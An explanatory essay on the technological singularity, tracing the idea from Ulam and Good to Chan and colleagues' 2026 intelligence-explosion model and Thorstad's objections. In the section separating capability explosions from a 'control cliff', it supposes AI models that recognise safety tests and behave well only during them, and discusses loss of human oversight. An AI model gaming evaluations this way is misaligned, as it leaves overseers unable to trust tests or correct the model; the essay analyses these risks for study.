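# The technological singularity: capability explosions, sudden loss of control, and how to tell them from gradual progress

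## What is meant by a technological singularity?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which minds more capable than human ones make technology advance so fast that past trends no longer help predict the future. In the version debated today, those minds are artificial intelligence (AI) systems that become good enough at AI research to help build better AI systems. The better systems speed up the research again, and progress that would have taken decades takes years or months. The idea is older than most of the field, and the people who developed it did not all mean the same thing by it.

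### Where the word comes from

In *John von Neumann*, an obituary of his friend, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology. This progress seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. Ulam gave the conversation one sentence, which contains nothing about intelligent machines. He did not record who chose the word "singularity", though later writers routinely credit it to von Neumann.

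The idea of machines that design better machines came from the British statistician I. J. Good. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), an early sketch, he proposed educating a machine, teaching it its own construction and asking it to design a larger and more economical one. He expected "explosive development in science", meaning development far faster than any science had yet seen, and guessed it would come in 1978. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he named the process an "intelligence explosion". He reasoned that a machine that outdoes people at every intellectual activity would also outdo them at designing machines. Good did not call this mechanism a singularity.

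*The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), by the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, combined the mechanism with the word "singularity". Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. Without it, he thought, the world would merely gain more technical riches than it could absorb. He saw four possible routes to it: AI, computer networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. He was most interested in how the future looks from before the singularity. He reported that science-fiction writers had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future", and he placed the singularity where "our models must be discarded". He wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030, which is still four years away.

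The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the idea famous and changed it again. In *The Six Epochs* (2005), the opening chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near*, the singularity is a period caused by the exponential growth of information technology in general, and it ends with people merging with their machines. He dates it to 2045. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, which reconstructs his reasoning, traces the date largely to a projection of hardware prices combined with a guess about how much machine computation would disrupt society, and the date depends heavily on that guess.

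### Three claims under one name

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, sorted these meanings into three schools in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007). He separated a modest core claim from a strong one in each school.

Accelerating change is Kurzweil's school. Its core claim is that technological progress speeds up further progress, so people who expect the next few decades to bring as much change as the last few will underestimate what's coming. Its strong claim is that change also follows smooth curves, so we can predict fairly precisely when we will reach future thresholds, including the arrival of AI.

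In the "event horizon" sense of the singularity, which comes from Vinge, the future will be different in kind once technology improves on human brains, because all progress so far has come from those brains. The strong form of this claim is that nobody can predict what a smarter mind will do without being equally smart. For example, one would have to play chess as well as the computer Deep Blue to know where it will move. The strong form goes too far even for Deep Blue, since a spectator who cannot predict any of its moves can still predict that it will win.

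The idea of an intelligence explosion comes from I. J. Good. Intelligence produces technology, so a technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. The strong claim is that each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a supercritical nuclear chain reaction, and that intelligence rises far beyond human level before physical limits stop it.

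Yudkowsky pointed out that the three schools' core claims support one another, but their strong claims conflict. For example, anyone who extends a smooth hardware curve to 2099 assumes that forecasting still works after smarter minds arrive and that those minds will not change the curve. Evidence for one school is therefore not necessarily evidence for another. Decades of steady improvement in chips are good evidence for accelerating change, but they don't show whether a loop of improvement run by AI would become self-sustaining.

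After several years of conferences and an edited volume, Amnon Eden (2016) concluded in *The Singularity Controversy* that every careful account combines a different set of three ideas: acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. His acceleration is close to Yudkowsky's accelerating change, and he explains discontinuity through the same image of an event horizon, the boundary of a black hole, which an outside observer cannot see past. He does not list the feedback loop separately. Superintelligence is an outcome that could come from such a loop, from ordinary human research or from enhanced human brains. Eden himself complains that the press confuses the AI scenario, which authors usually present as a danger, with the human-enhancement scenario, which they usually present as salvation.

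Eden's list fairly describes what the literature has in common. It is less useful for testing anything, because people can accept two of the ingredients and reject the third. In Eden's own account, for example, the physicist Eric Chaisson accepts acceleration and superintelligence but sees no reason to rank the step above earlier leaps in the complexity of the universe.

### How people build AI systems, and where an AI can help

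Whether the loop exists depends on what AI research consists of. A frontier model, one of the most capable AI models of its day, is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a vast set of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers write a training program and supply data, and the program adjusts the weights until the model performs well.

The work is a cycle. Researchers think of a change, such as a new network design, a better mixture of data or a different way of scoring answers, and engineers turn it into code. A full training run ties up thousands of expensive chips for weeks or months, so the team tries the change on small models first and carries over only what works. The full run begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict enormous quantities of text and other data. In post-training, the model practises tasks, and a human or automatic grader rewards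 good results. The developers then test what the model can do and whether it behaves dangerously, and the results prompt the next round of ideas.

An AI can help at every one of these stages. It can suggest ideas, write code, run small experiments and interpret them, generate or grade practice tasks, watch a training run for faults, and carry out evaluations. *When AI builds itself*, a 2026 account by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, divides the work into engineering and research. In engineering, according to the company, people still give Claude a goal but no longer need to give it a method. In research, Claude can match or beat skilled humans at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but it is still much weaker at deciding which problems are worth pursuing.

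The degree of AI involvement in AI research matters, but the usual terms obscure it. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude was "leading" 26% of its model research and development. Huamani (2026) explained in *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* that "leading" meant Claude could complete most of a task from a high-level instruction, under human supervision. About 90% of the work involved "collaboration", in which Claude does large chunks of work under close human direction.

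"Recursive self-improvement" is an even vaguer term. Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) found that some leading companies use it whenever AI helps make better models, and others only when AI does so fully autonomously. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses it in the broad sense, including cases where humans still do almost all the work or where the gains soon fizzle out. The broad sense is more useful because it doesn't assume that the feedback loop speeds up or that humans drop out of it, so both can be tested against evidence.

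AI progress can also be divided into hardware and software progress. Hardware progress means more or better chips, which give developers more compute (the computing hardware and processing time used to train models, run them and carry out experiments). Software progress means better algorithms, data and code, which get more out of existing chips. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, by the research organisation Forethought, identifies three feedback loops: AI could improve software, improve chip design and technology, or improve and expand chip production. Forethought expects AI to automate the software loop first. That loop also has the shortest delays, since each cycle requires only training a new model, while each cycle of the production loop requires new factories.

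Ord puts the delay at decades for a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology, months for a better method of pretraining, and seconds for a better scaffold, the ordinary software through which a model uses tools. Much of the debate therefore concerns a software-driven explosion, in which AI progress keeps accelerating while the amount of compute stays roughly fixed. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) defines such an explosion by a growth rate that progress itself keeps raising, which excludes a temporary spurt.

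### Steady, accelerating and singular growth

A quantity grows exponentially when it increases by the same percentage in every period, so each doubling takes as long as the one before. Such growth can be slow, although in everyday speech "exponential" means very fast. Savings at 2% annual interest grow exponentially and take 35 years to double.

Growth is super-exponential when its percentage rate keeps rising and eventually exceeds any fixed level. Each doubling then takes less time than the last, and the curve eventually overtakes every exponential. A finite-time singularity is a more extreme case, in which doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit before a definite date, and the equation has no finite value at that date.

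The table gives an example of each, all starting with a doubling that takes two years.

| Growth pattern | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Total time for 10 doublings | Total time for 100 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 24 months | 24 months | 24 months | 24 months | 20 years | 200 years |
| Super-exponential, no singularity | 24 months | 12 months | 8 months | 6 months | 5.9 years | 10.4 years |
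| Finite-time singularity | 24 months | 12 months | 6 months | 3 months | just under 4 years | just under 4 years |

The bottom row is a toy model by Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI, which Ord retells. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and AI researchers running on those computers take over improving them. After one doubling the researchers think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on. Any number of doublings then takes less than four years in total.

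The two accelerating rows agree for the first three years. An observer who had recorded two doublings could not tell them apart, even though one curve reaches infinity at a finite date and the other keeps growing without ever doing so. Ord warns of a similar case, in which monthly growth rises from 10% to 20% to 30%. The implied doubling time falls from about seven months to under three, which looks like the approach to a singularity, but if the pattern continued the quantity would stay finite at every date. In the model of *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, sustained acceleration and a finite-time singularity always occur together. Ord's examples show that this is true only of particular equations.

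Hardly anyone expects a real quantity to become infinite. Ord doubts that anybody working on these models does, and he treats the date when a model reaches infinity as a sign that the model must break down before then. Kurzweil, the best-known forecaster of the singularity, also wrote that growth rates would strictly remain finite and would only look like a rupture. The "double exponential" growth he claimed to see in the history of technology belongs in the middle row of the table, so he was not predicting a singularity in the mathematical sense.

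Some authors do include infinity in the definition. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) calls it a weak singularity when machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and a strong one when it approaches infinity in finite time. The strong version appeals because it removes arguments about thresholds, since a quantity that goes to infinity passes all of them. But this works only if the quantity measures intelligence. Ord's counterexample is the average time a system runs between mistakes, which becomes infinite once the system stops making mistakes at a particular kind of task, even though it may still be poor at everything else.

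### Two separate hypotheses

None of these curves describes human control, but writers on the singularity often add its loss. Vinge wrote of "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control". *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) likewise describes feedback loops that accelerate capabilities beyond human control, as if the acceleration and the loss of control were one event. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects to the related habit of coupling a technological discontinuity with a social upheaval. People can see the technology coming, and may hasten, constrain or stop it. Good was more careful than most of his successors. He predicted an intelligence explosion but did not assume how control would turn out, calling the ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

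The term "technological singularity" covers two hypotheses here. The first is a capability explosion, in which AI accelerates AI progress so sharply that years of advances happen in months or less. The second is a control cliff, a point at which a small rise in the capability or autonomy of AI systems causes a large, hard-to-reverse fall in people's ability to oversee and correct them.

A capability explosion and a sudden loss of control can each happen without the other. Progress could explode while developers keep control, for example by pausing between generations of models and using AI-assisted monitoring that improves as fast as the models do. Models could also improve at a steady pace until a modest gain in ability lets them recognise safety tests and behave well only during them, which would make the tests worthless. An explosion might well make a sudden loss of control more likely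 or harder to survive, but that causal claim needs its own evidence. Ord argues that an explosion would probably speed up the development of capabilities relative to safety research, and that bigger jumps between models would give society less chance to learn from moderately powerful ones.

Both hypotheses may also be false. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, responding in Scientific American to Anthropic's warnings about self-improving AI, expected the technology to keep progressing, perhaps faster, but did not see it as a game changer.

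## Why would AI that improves AI cause an explosion?

The case for a capability explosion begins with a short argument by I. J. Good. He had an early version in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), where he predicted that people would put a good enough machine to work designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would then "clearly occur". Six years later, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, he set it out in three steps:

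1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines, and an intelligence explosion would follow.

The argument has a small gap, because steps 1 and 2 compare the machine with people, while step 3 compares the new machine with the old one. The philosopher David Chalmers closed the gap in *The Singularity* (2010). People built the first ultraintelligent machine, so it is one of the machines that people can design. Since it is a better designer than people, it can design a machine better than the best of those, and therefore better than itself.

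That gets Good one better machine. He called the explosion unquestionable, but he did not say how much better the next machine would be or how long it would take to build. A teacher in an audience at Berkeley showed Chalmers how much this matters, in an exchange that Chalmers retells in a second article, *The Singularity* (2012). A superteacher is a person taught to surpass every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could teach even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow, yet nobody expects one. A teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and there is a limit to how much the human brain can absorb. Anyone who accepts Good's argument has to explain why designing AI is different.

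### From human-level AI to superintelligence

Chalmers rebuilt the argument so that sceptics would have to say which part they reject. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises:

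- Equivalence: there will be AI before long.
- Extension: if there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
- Amplification: if there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

He uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. Going from AI to AI++ in sixty years would fit his claim, but it would be far too slow to count as a capability explosion.

Chalmers argues for the equivalence premise on the grounds that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too. He also argues that the brain is a machine that people could eventually emulate. In 2010 he wrote that he would be surprised if human-level AI arrived within thirty years. The premise is easier to believe now. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report that the best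 systems finish AI research tasks that take human experts hours or days, whereas in 2023 they managed only tasks that take seconds.

The extension premise depends on whether people make the first human-level AI by what Chalmers calls an "extendible" method, one that developers can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary human reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, because parents can't make their children more intelligent by getting better at reproducing. Brain emulation may have the same problem, since a more exact copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning is extendible, because developers can improve the learning algorithm and train for longer. Since today's systems come from machine learning, the premise looks fairly secure unless human intelligence is near a natural ceiling. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising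 if evolution had stopped near such a ceiling.

The argument depends mostly on the amplification premise. Chalmers defends it with what he calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Suppose people build a machine 10% more intelligent than themselves. If the thesis holds, that machine can design one at least 10% more intelligent than itself, and so on. At 10% per generation, the 49th machine would be more than a hundred times as intelligent as the people who built the first. The argument only needs the thesis to hold along one line of machines, for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence.

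Chalmers also restated the argument without assuming that intelligence is a single measurable thing. His version needs only some capacity that can be used to improve itself, such as programming ability, and a link between that capacity and others that people care about. The link might be weak, so an explosion in programming ability need not bring one in wisdom, or even in skill at biology.

Finally, Chalmers adds "absent defeaters" to every premise. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Examples include wars, resource shortages, laws against building such systems, and a lack of interest in building them. Chalmers considers a lack of motivation, or active prevention, the most likely obstacle. So even if he is right about everything else, he has shown what people and machines could do, but they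 might still choose not to.

### A loop that runs for ever without exploding

The proportionality thesis could fail even if the loop never stopped. Chalmers gives an example in which a 10% gain in one generation leads to a 5% gain in the next, then 2.5%, and so on. The table shows these shrinking gains for a line of machines whose human designers score 100 on some scale of intelligence, alongside a line in which every generation gains 10%.

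| Generation | Every gain is 10% | Each gain is half the last |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 121 | 115.5 |
| 3 | 133 | 118.4 |
| 5 | 161 | 120.6 |
| 10 | 259 | 121.3 |
| 50 | 11,739 | 121.4 |

The right-hand column shows recursive self-improvement in the full sense, since every machine builds a better one, forever. But the improvement has little value because no machine gets past 122.

The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected to Chalmers that a series of ever smaller increases reaches a limit. Chalmers replied that his argument rules out such a series, because he had defined each generation as better than the last by at least a fixed amount. That makes the logic valid, but McDermott's doubt still applies to whether real machines could keep improving by that amount.

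If each generation takes a year, the middle column's gain of 10% per generation is ordinary exponential growth of 10% a year, which isn't an explosion yet either. The growth rate rises only if the gains get larger or the generations get shorter. Chalmers expects shorter generations because the machines would run on much faster hardware than a brain.

He also argues that even if machines hit a ceiling not far above human intelligence, they could still far surpass us, mostly through speed and numbers. He imagines a system that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, achieved in five years. Such a system would not need any single thought far beyond human ability.

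### What an AI gets back from improving itself

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky reframed the proportionality thesis as a question about returns on investment. He asked how much extra cognitive work an AI gains by investing the results of its cognitive work in better algorithms or more computing power for itself.

Yudkowsky illustrates the question with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. The reaction depended on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to. It grows if k is above 1 and dies away if k is below 1. Fermi's reactor ran at k = 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. It grew so slowly because about 0.6% of the neutrons came out after a delay, and without them k would have been below 1. If the immediate neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, the output would have doubled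 every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky doesn't claim that AI resembles uranium, but the example shows that the speed of growth depends on how long each round takes as well as on the return from each round.

He then describes three possible worlds. In an "intelligence fizzle" (k below 1), exponentially greater effort produces only steady gains, and self-improvement eventually stops. In an "intelligence combustion" (k just above 1), AI gradually raises the growth rate of the whole economy. In an "intelligence explosion", k is well above 1 and each round of self-improvement is quick.

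Yudkowsky favours the explosion view, and his main argument for it is good. Farming, science and computers gave people more wealth and knowledge, but nobody could use these to get a larger brain or faster neurons, so roughly the same brain produced all of human technology. An AI could use its gains to improve its own intelligence, so its growth should be steeper than ours. By the same reasoning, he expects that engineers who think faster would speed up chip progress.

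His evidence is weaker than his reasoning. For instance, he argues that gains in intelligence did not become exponentially harder, because evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as it had taken to reach *Homo erectus*. He calls this version of the argument incredibly oversimplified. He also lists a dozen other growth processes, from chess programs to scientific papers, and finds curves of nearly every shape. He concludes that no single law covers them and that researchers should model the causes of each.

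### AI as a research workforce

Chan and colleagues, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published the most prominent recent version of the argument in September 2026. Olson (2026) reported in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* that OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic also signed it. Some of these people help run the companies that would set off the explosion, so they know the work better than outsiders do but also have a stake in it seeming important.

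In the proposed mechanism, AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce as they get better and faster at AI research. That workforce then produces better AI systems, which enlarge it again. This could start without any machine being an all-round genius, because systems only as good as human experts would be enough if developers can run a great many of them.

By a rough estimate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million AI researchers, whereas leading AI companies employ thousands of human researchers. OpenAI can generate around 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) a day. On one set of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million, though Chan and colleagues allow for an error of about ten times in either direction. The estimate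 assumes that an expert-level system would cost about as much to run as today's systems, and that the company would use all of its capacity for running models on research, leaving none for customers.

The second half of the loop would then make the workforce grow. They calculate that under full automation, even the current pace of efficiency improvements would multiply the workforce a hundredfold in months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

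A hundred times as many researchers won't make a hundred times as much progress. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers duplicate one another's work, and that a huge number of mediocre ones may be no substitute for one genius. They name four things that could hold the loop back: diminishing returns, limits on compute and data, tasks that resist automation, and steps that take time, such as long training runs. They replace the proportionality thesis with something researchers can try to measure, namely whether the workforce grows faster than the problems get harder.

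### Thorstad's case against the growth assumptions

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to the human level. He disputes the growth that is supposed to come next, giving five reasons to doubt it and then criticizing two well-known arguments for it.

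He first argues that the burden of proof is on those who expect machine intelligence to grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude beyond ours. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and fast growth in the past is poor evidence because it often flattens out. In 1960, a model of accelerating population growth predicted that the world's population would become infinite in 2026. Growth slowed instead, and in 2019 the United Nations projected that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

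This objection is strong against Bostrom's model but weaker against Chan and colleagues, who claim much less. They think AI could compress years of progress into months, and they accept that the acceleration must end when it reaches physical and computational limits. A burst that ended after a few years could meet their definition without raising intelligence by orders of magnitude.

Thorstad's next reason is that good ideas become harder to find, because researchers find the easy ones first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research led to more than forty approved drugs, but by the 2000s it led to less than one. He adds that using AI systems as researchers wouldn't avoid the problem, since the remaining ideas are harder to find no matter who looks for them.

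Thorstad is right that research gets harder as the easy discoveries are made, and Chan and colleagues agree with him. But that alone doesn't determine how fast a field progresses, because the number of researchers can grow too. In Thorstad's own example of computer chips, research productivity fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, yet chips kept improving exponentially because companies added more people and money. If AI research were automated, the research itself would supply the extra researchers. Whether it would supply them fast enough to offset the growing difficulty is an open question. Thorstad's examples can't answer it, because in fields such as drug discovery the products don't help with further research.

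His third reason is bottlenecks. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process as much as they like but can't speed up the last tenth at all, the whole process gets at most ten times faster. This is a stronger argument against endless acceleration than against a capability explosion, since research that runs ten times faster would make ten years of progress in one. The last tenth may also become faster. Chan and colleagues cite an economic model in which fast enough automation of both hardware and software research overcomes such bottlenecks, though they admit that nobody has data on which tasks will stay difficult.

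Physical limits are another reason to doubt an explosion. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, they overheat if engineers pack them too closely, and new chip factories cost billions. These facts are strong evidence against an explosion that needs ever better chips, but weaker evidence against one driven by software. Software must have limits too, but nobody knows how far away they are.

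Thorstad's last general reason for doubt is that computing power has grown exponentially for decades, while performance at chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction has grown only linearly. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, but hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. If intelligence grows so much more slowly than its inputs, explosive growth in intelligence would require implausibly fast growth in those inputs.

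One reply is that hardware is only one ingredient. Yudkowsky notes that the chess program Deep Rybka 3 earned a rating of 3,202 on about a fifth of the computing power that Deep Blue had used to reach about 2,700. Another is that whether progress follows "a straight line" depends on the scale. Each extra 100 rating points multiplies a player's odds against a fixed opponent by the same factor, so a linear rise in ratings is an exponential rise in odds. Chalmers had already conceded that his argument can succeed on one measure of intelligence and fail on another. Chan and colleagues partly avoid this problem by counting researchers instead of measuring intelligence, but they face a similar one, calling it frustratingly unclear how to combine cheaper systems and more capable ones into a single measure of progress.

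Thorstad then turns to Chalmers's thin evidence for the proportionality thesis. Chalmers observed that a small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is one data point from the beginning of computing, when all the easy discoveries were still available. He adds that it confuses intelligence with the ability to design intelligent systems, since many people may have been more intelligent than Turing without being able to do what he did. Chalmers can avoid the confusion by talking about design ability throughout, as his restated argument allows, but he has no good answer to the complaint about the single data point, so Thorstad wins this exchange. Chalmers had admitted in 2012 that he had no knockdown argument, and that the prospects for a singularity might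 depend largely on this thesis.

His argument also succeeds against Bostrom, who calculates a system's rate of improvement by dividing the effort put into improving it by its "recalcitrance", or resistance to improvement. If effort grows in proportion to the system's intelligence and recalcitrance stays the same, intelligence grows exponentially. For intelligence to become infinite in finite time, Bostrom assumes that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises. He bases this on the history of computing, which he treats as rapid improvement from constant effort. But the eighteen-fold fall in the productivity of chip research shows that the effort was far from constant. The model that Chan and colleagues use can produce acceleration even if problems get harder, as long as the workforce grows quickly enough.

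### Can one system pull ahead of the world around it?

Other critics think Good looked for intelligence in the wrong place. The economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this in a long exchange of blog posts in late 2008. According to Yudkowsky's later summary, which Hanson had not confirmed, Hanson thinks progress comes from an economy of billions of people who trade, invent and build on one another's work. On this view, a single AI would be a tiny part of that economy, so its efforts to improve itself would hardly matter next to everyone else's. AI would speed up growth gradually, as it took over more of the world's thinking.

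Hanson's point is a good argument against a lone program outgrowing the world from a basement. It is less convincing against Chan and colleagues, because one company's data centres might run more expert-level researchers than the whole field of AI employs, and that would not be a tiny part of AI research. The disagreement is also smaller than it looks, because Hanson expects an enormous acceleration too, but one spread across the economy. He predicted that the world economy would eventually double in somewhere between a month and a year.

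The AI researcher François Chollet made a related objection in a 2017 essay. He argued that intelligence always works within a body, an environment and a culture, and that most of what people can do comes from the civilisation around them. In his view, a better brain alone would soon run into the limits of its surroundings. Chalmers had already answered similar points from other critics. He wrote that if bodies and culture matter, developers can give an AI a robotic body and the company of other intelligent systems.

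That shows an AI could have surroundings, but not that they would keep up with it. Whether they would depends heavily on the kind of work. An AI improving AI can change some code, run a test and see the result quickly. In biology, as Chan and colleagues point out, feedback from the real world may be slower, noisier and more expensive. So Chollet's objection is stronger against an explosion in all of science than against one in AI research.

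### What is the "self" in self-improvement?

Recent models have improved fastest at tasks where a program can check the answer automatically, such as mathematics and coding. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the writer Eryk Salvaggio (2026) accepts that coding is one of these tasks, but doubts that better coding brings the other abilities a self-improving system would need. Using many AI agents also adds less variety than it seems to, because the agents are usually copies with the same training. He expects their ideas to converge without new input.

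He supports this with an experiment from the summer of 2026. Researchers gave AI agents the questions from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, but not the papers themselves. The agents had to design and run their own studies, and the human authors graded the results. The agents could handle the engineering, but they made poor use of feedback and did not start again when an approach was clearly failing.

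This is good evidence that those agents could not run the loop alone. It is weaker evidence about a loop that includes people, or about later models. Chan and colleagues cite a study in which AI predicted more accurately than human experts, in some situations, which research ideas would work. Both results can be true, since it is easier to choose between someone else's ideas than to notice that your own has failed. But as long as people have to notice the failures, the loop can go no faster than they do.

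Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, answer Salvaggio's question more exactly. They separate what changes from the "improver", the mechanism that proposes changes, tests them and decides which to keep. What changes might be a model's weights, the software around the model or the tasks on which it trains. They call the loop recursive only when it also changes the improver, so that the system gets better at producing further improvements. If a laboratory released a better coding agent every month but used the same method each time, its ability to make improvements would not have grown.

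On this account, the "self" can be a whole company, with its staff, models and computers, rather than a single machine. Chan and colleagues describe a mechanism of this kind. But better test results wouldn't be enough to establish their claim, because a model that does better on tests may be no better at making its successor. To find out whether it is, developers would have to give successive models the same starting system and resources, and measure how much each one could improve that system.

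## Which kinds of feedback lead to runaway growth?

Better AI systems speed up progress by enlarging the research workforce, but each advance leaves harder problems, which slow progress down. In 1995, the economist Charles Jones introduced an equation for how workforce size and problem difficulty affect progress, to explain why it takes ever more researchers to keep technology improving at a steady rate. Chan and colleagues apply it to AI.

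### The growth equation

Let A stand for the quality of AI software and t for time. The equation is

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

The left-hand side is the speed at which A increases. E is effective research labour, measured in human-equivalent researchers. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much progress speeds up when more researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number raises the speed by only 41%, because researchers duplicate work and get in one another's way.

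The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Its role is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the percentage growth rate:

growth rate = E^λ / A^β

If β is 1 and the workforce stays the same, the growth rate of A halves every time A doubles. The growth rate stays constant only if E^λ rises as fast as A^β. The ratio λ/β, which researchers call the returns to research effort and write as r, is therefore the number of doublings of A that one doubling of the workforce can sustain. If r is 2, doubling the workforce sustains two doublings of A, while if r is 0.5, the workforce has to quadruple to sustain one.

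Better software doesn't create more human researchers, so their number is set outside the equation. Under full automation, better software does increase the effective number of researchers, which Chan and colleagues write as E = kA, where k is a constant. They derive this in two ways. If A measures how efficiently AI systems run, doubling A lets the same chips run twice as many automated researchers. If A measures how efficiently developers can train systems, doubling A makes the automated researchers more capable rather than more numerous. This second derivation also assumes that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to A, which Chan and colleagues call potentially questionable. In both cases the stock of chips stays fixed, so any acceleration comes from software alone.

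Putting kA in place of E gives

dA/dt = c · A^(1+λ−β)

where c is another constant, equal to k^λ. The growth rate is now c · A^(λ−β), and everything depends on whether λ is larger than β. If it is smaller, the growth rate falls as A rises, and progress gradually fades. If the two are equal, A grows exponentially. If λ is larger, which is the same as saying that r is above 1, every improvement raises the growth rate and progress keeps accelerating. The reason is simple: one doubling of A doubles the workforce, and the doubled workforce can sustain r more doublings. So r does the same job here as the number k in Fermi's reactor, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to.

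Here r always means λ/β, including in Ord's results, although Ord uses r for the exponent 1+λ−β. Both quantities pass 1 when λ equals β, but elsewhere they can differ a lot. For example, if λ is 0.6 and β is 0.3, λ/β is 2 and Ord's exponent is 1.3.

When r is above 1, how sharply growth accelerates depends on the difference between λ and β. In the example just given, each doubling of A raises the growth rate by 23%. If λ were 2 and β were 1, r would still be 2, but each doubling of A would double the growth rate.

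### Ten times faster in 17 months

Chan and colleagues work through an example with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which are averages of estimates from the history of three subfields of AI research, so r is about 1.39. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ − β) = 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly the time software improvements alone have recently taken to halve the compute needed to train a system of a given ability.

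| Doubling | How long it takes | Months since the start | Software quality (start = 1) | Pace of progress afterwards (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 months | 4.5 | 2 | 1.3 |
| 2nd | 3.4 months | 7.9 | 4 | 1.7 |
| 3rd | 2.6 months | 10.6 | 8 | 2.3 |
| 5th | 1.5 months | 14.1 | 32 | 3.9 |
| 7th | 0.9 months | 16.1 | 128 | 6.6 |
| 9th | 0.5 months | 17.3 | 512 | 11.4 |
| 20th | 19 hours | 18.9 | about 1 million | about 220 |

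After about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, so progress that would have taken a year at the original pace takes about five weeks. That would be a capability explosion by the definition used here. Most of the speed-up comes late, and the pace has only doubled by the halfway point to the date at which the equation reaches infinity.

The λ value of 1.40 is surprisingly high, because Jones's reasoning about duplicated work implies that λ is at most 1, and Ord's version of the equation has that limit built in. A λ of 1.40 means that twice as many researchers make progress 2.6 times as fast, as if they helped one another more than they got in the way. If λ were 1 and r stayed the same, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months, which is slower but still an explosion.

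### Why infinity at 19 months isn't a forecast

Each doubling in the example takes about 76% as long as the one before, so the equation fits infinitely many doublings into a finite time of 4.5 / (1 − 0.763), or 19 months. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily this date moves. If 4.5 months is the doubling time implied by the initial growth rate, rather than the time A actually takes to double, the first doubling takes 3.9 months and the equation reaches infinity after 16.65 months.

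Nobody takes either date literally. The hundredth doubling in the example would take about 28 millionths of a second, in which light travels less than nine kilometres. Chan and colleagues explain that the equation breaks down because it lets unlimited labour produce unlimited progress in a limited time, whereas some problems must be solved one after another and computer speed is limited. They expect such limits to push r below 1 eventually. They add that economists have tested such equations on growth of a few percent a year, and nobody knows whether they work for growth many times faster.

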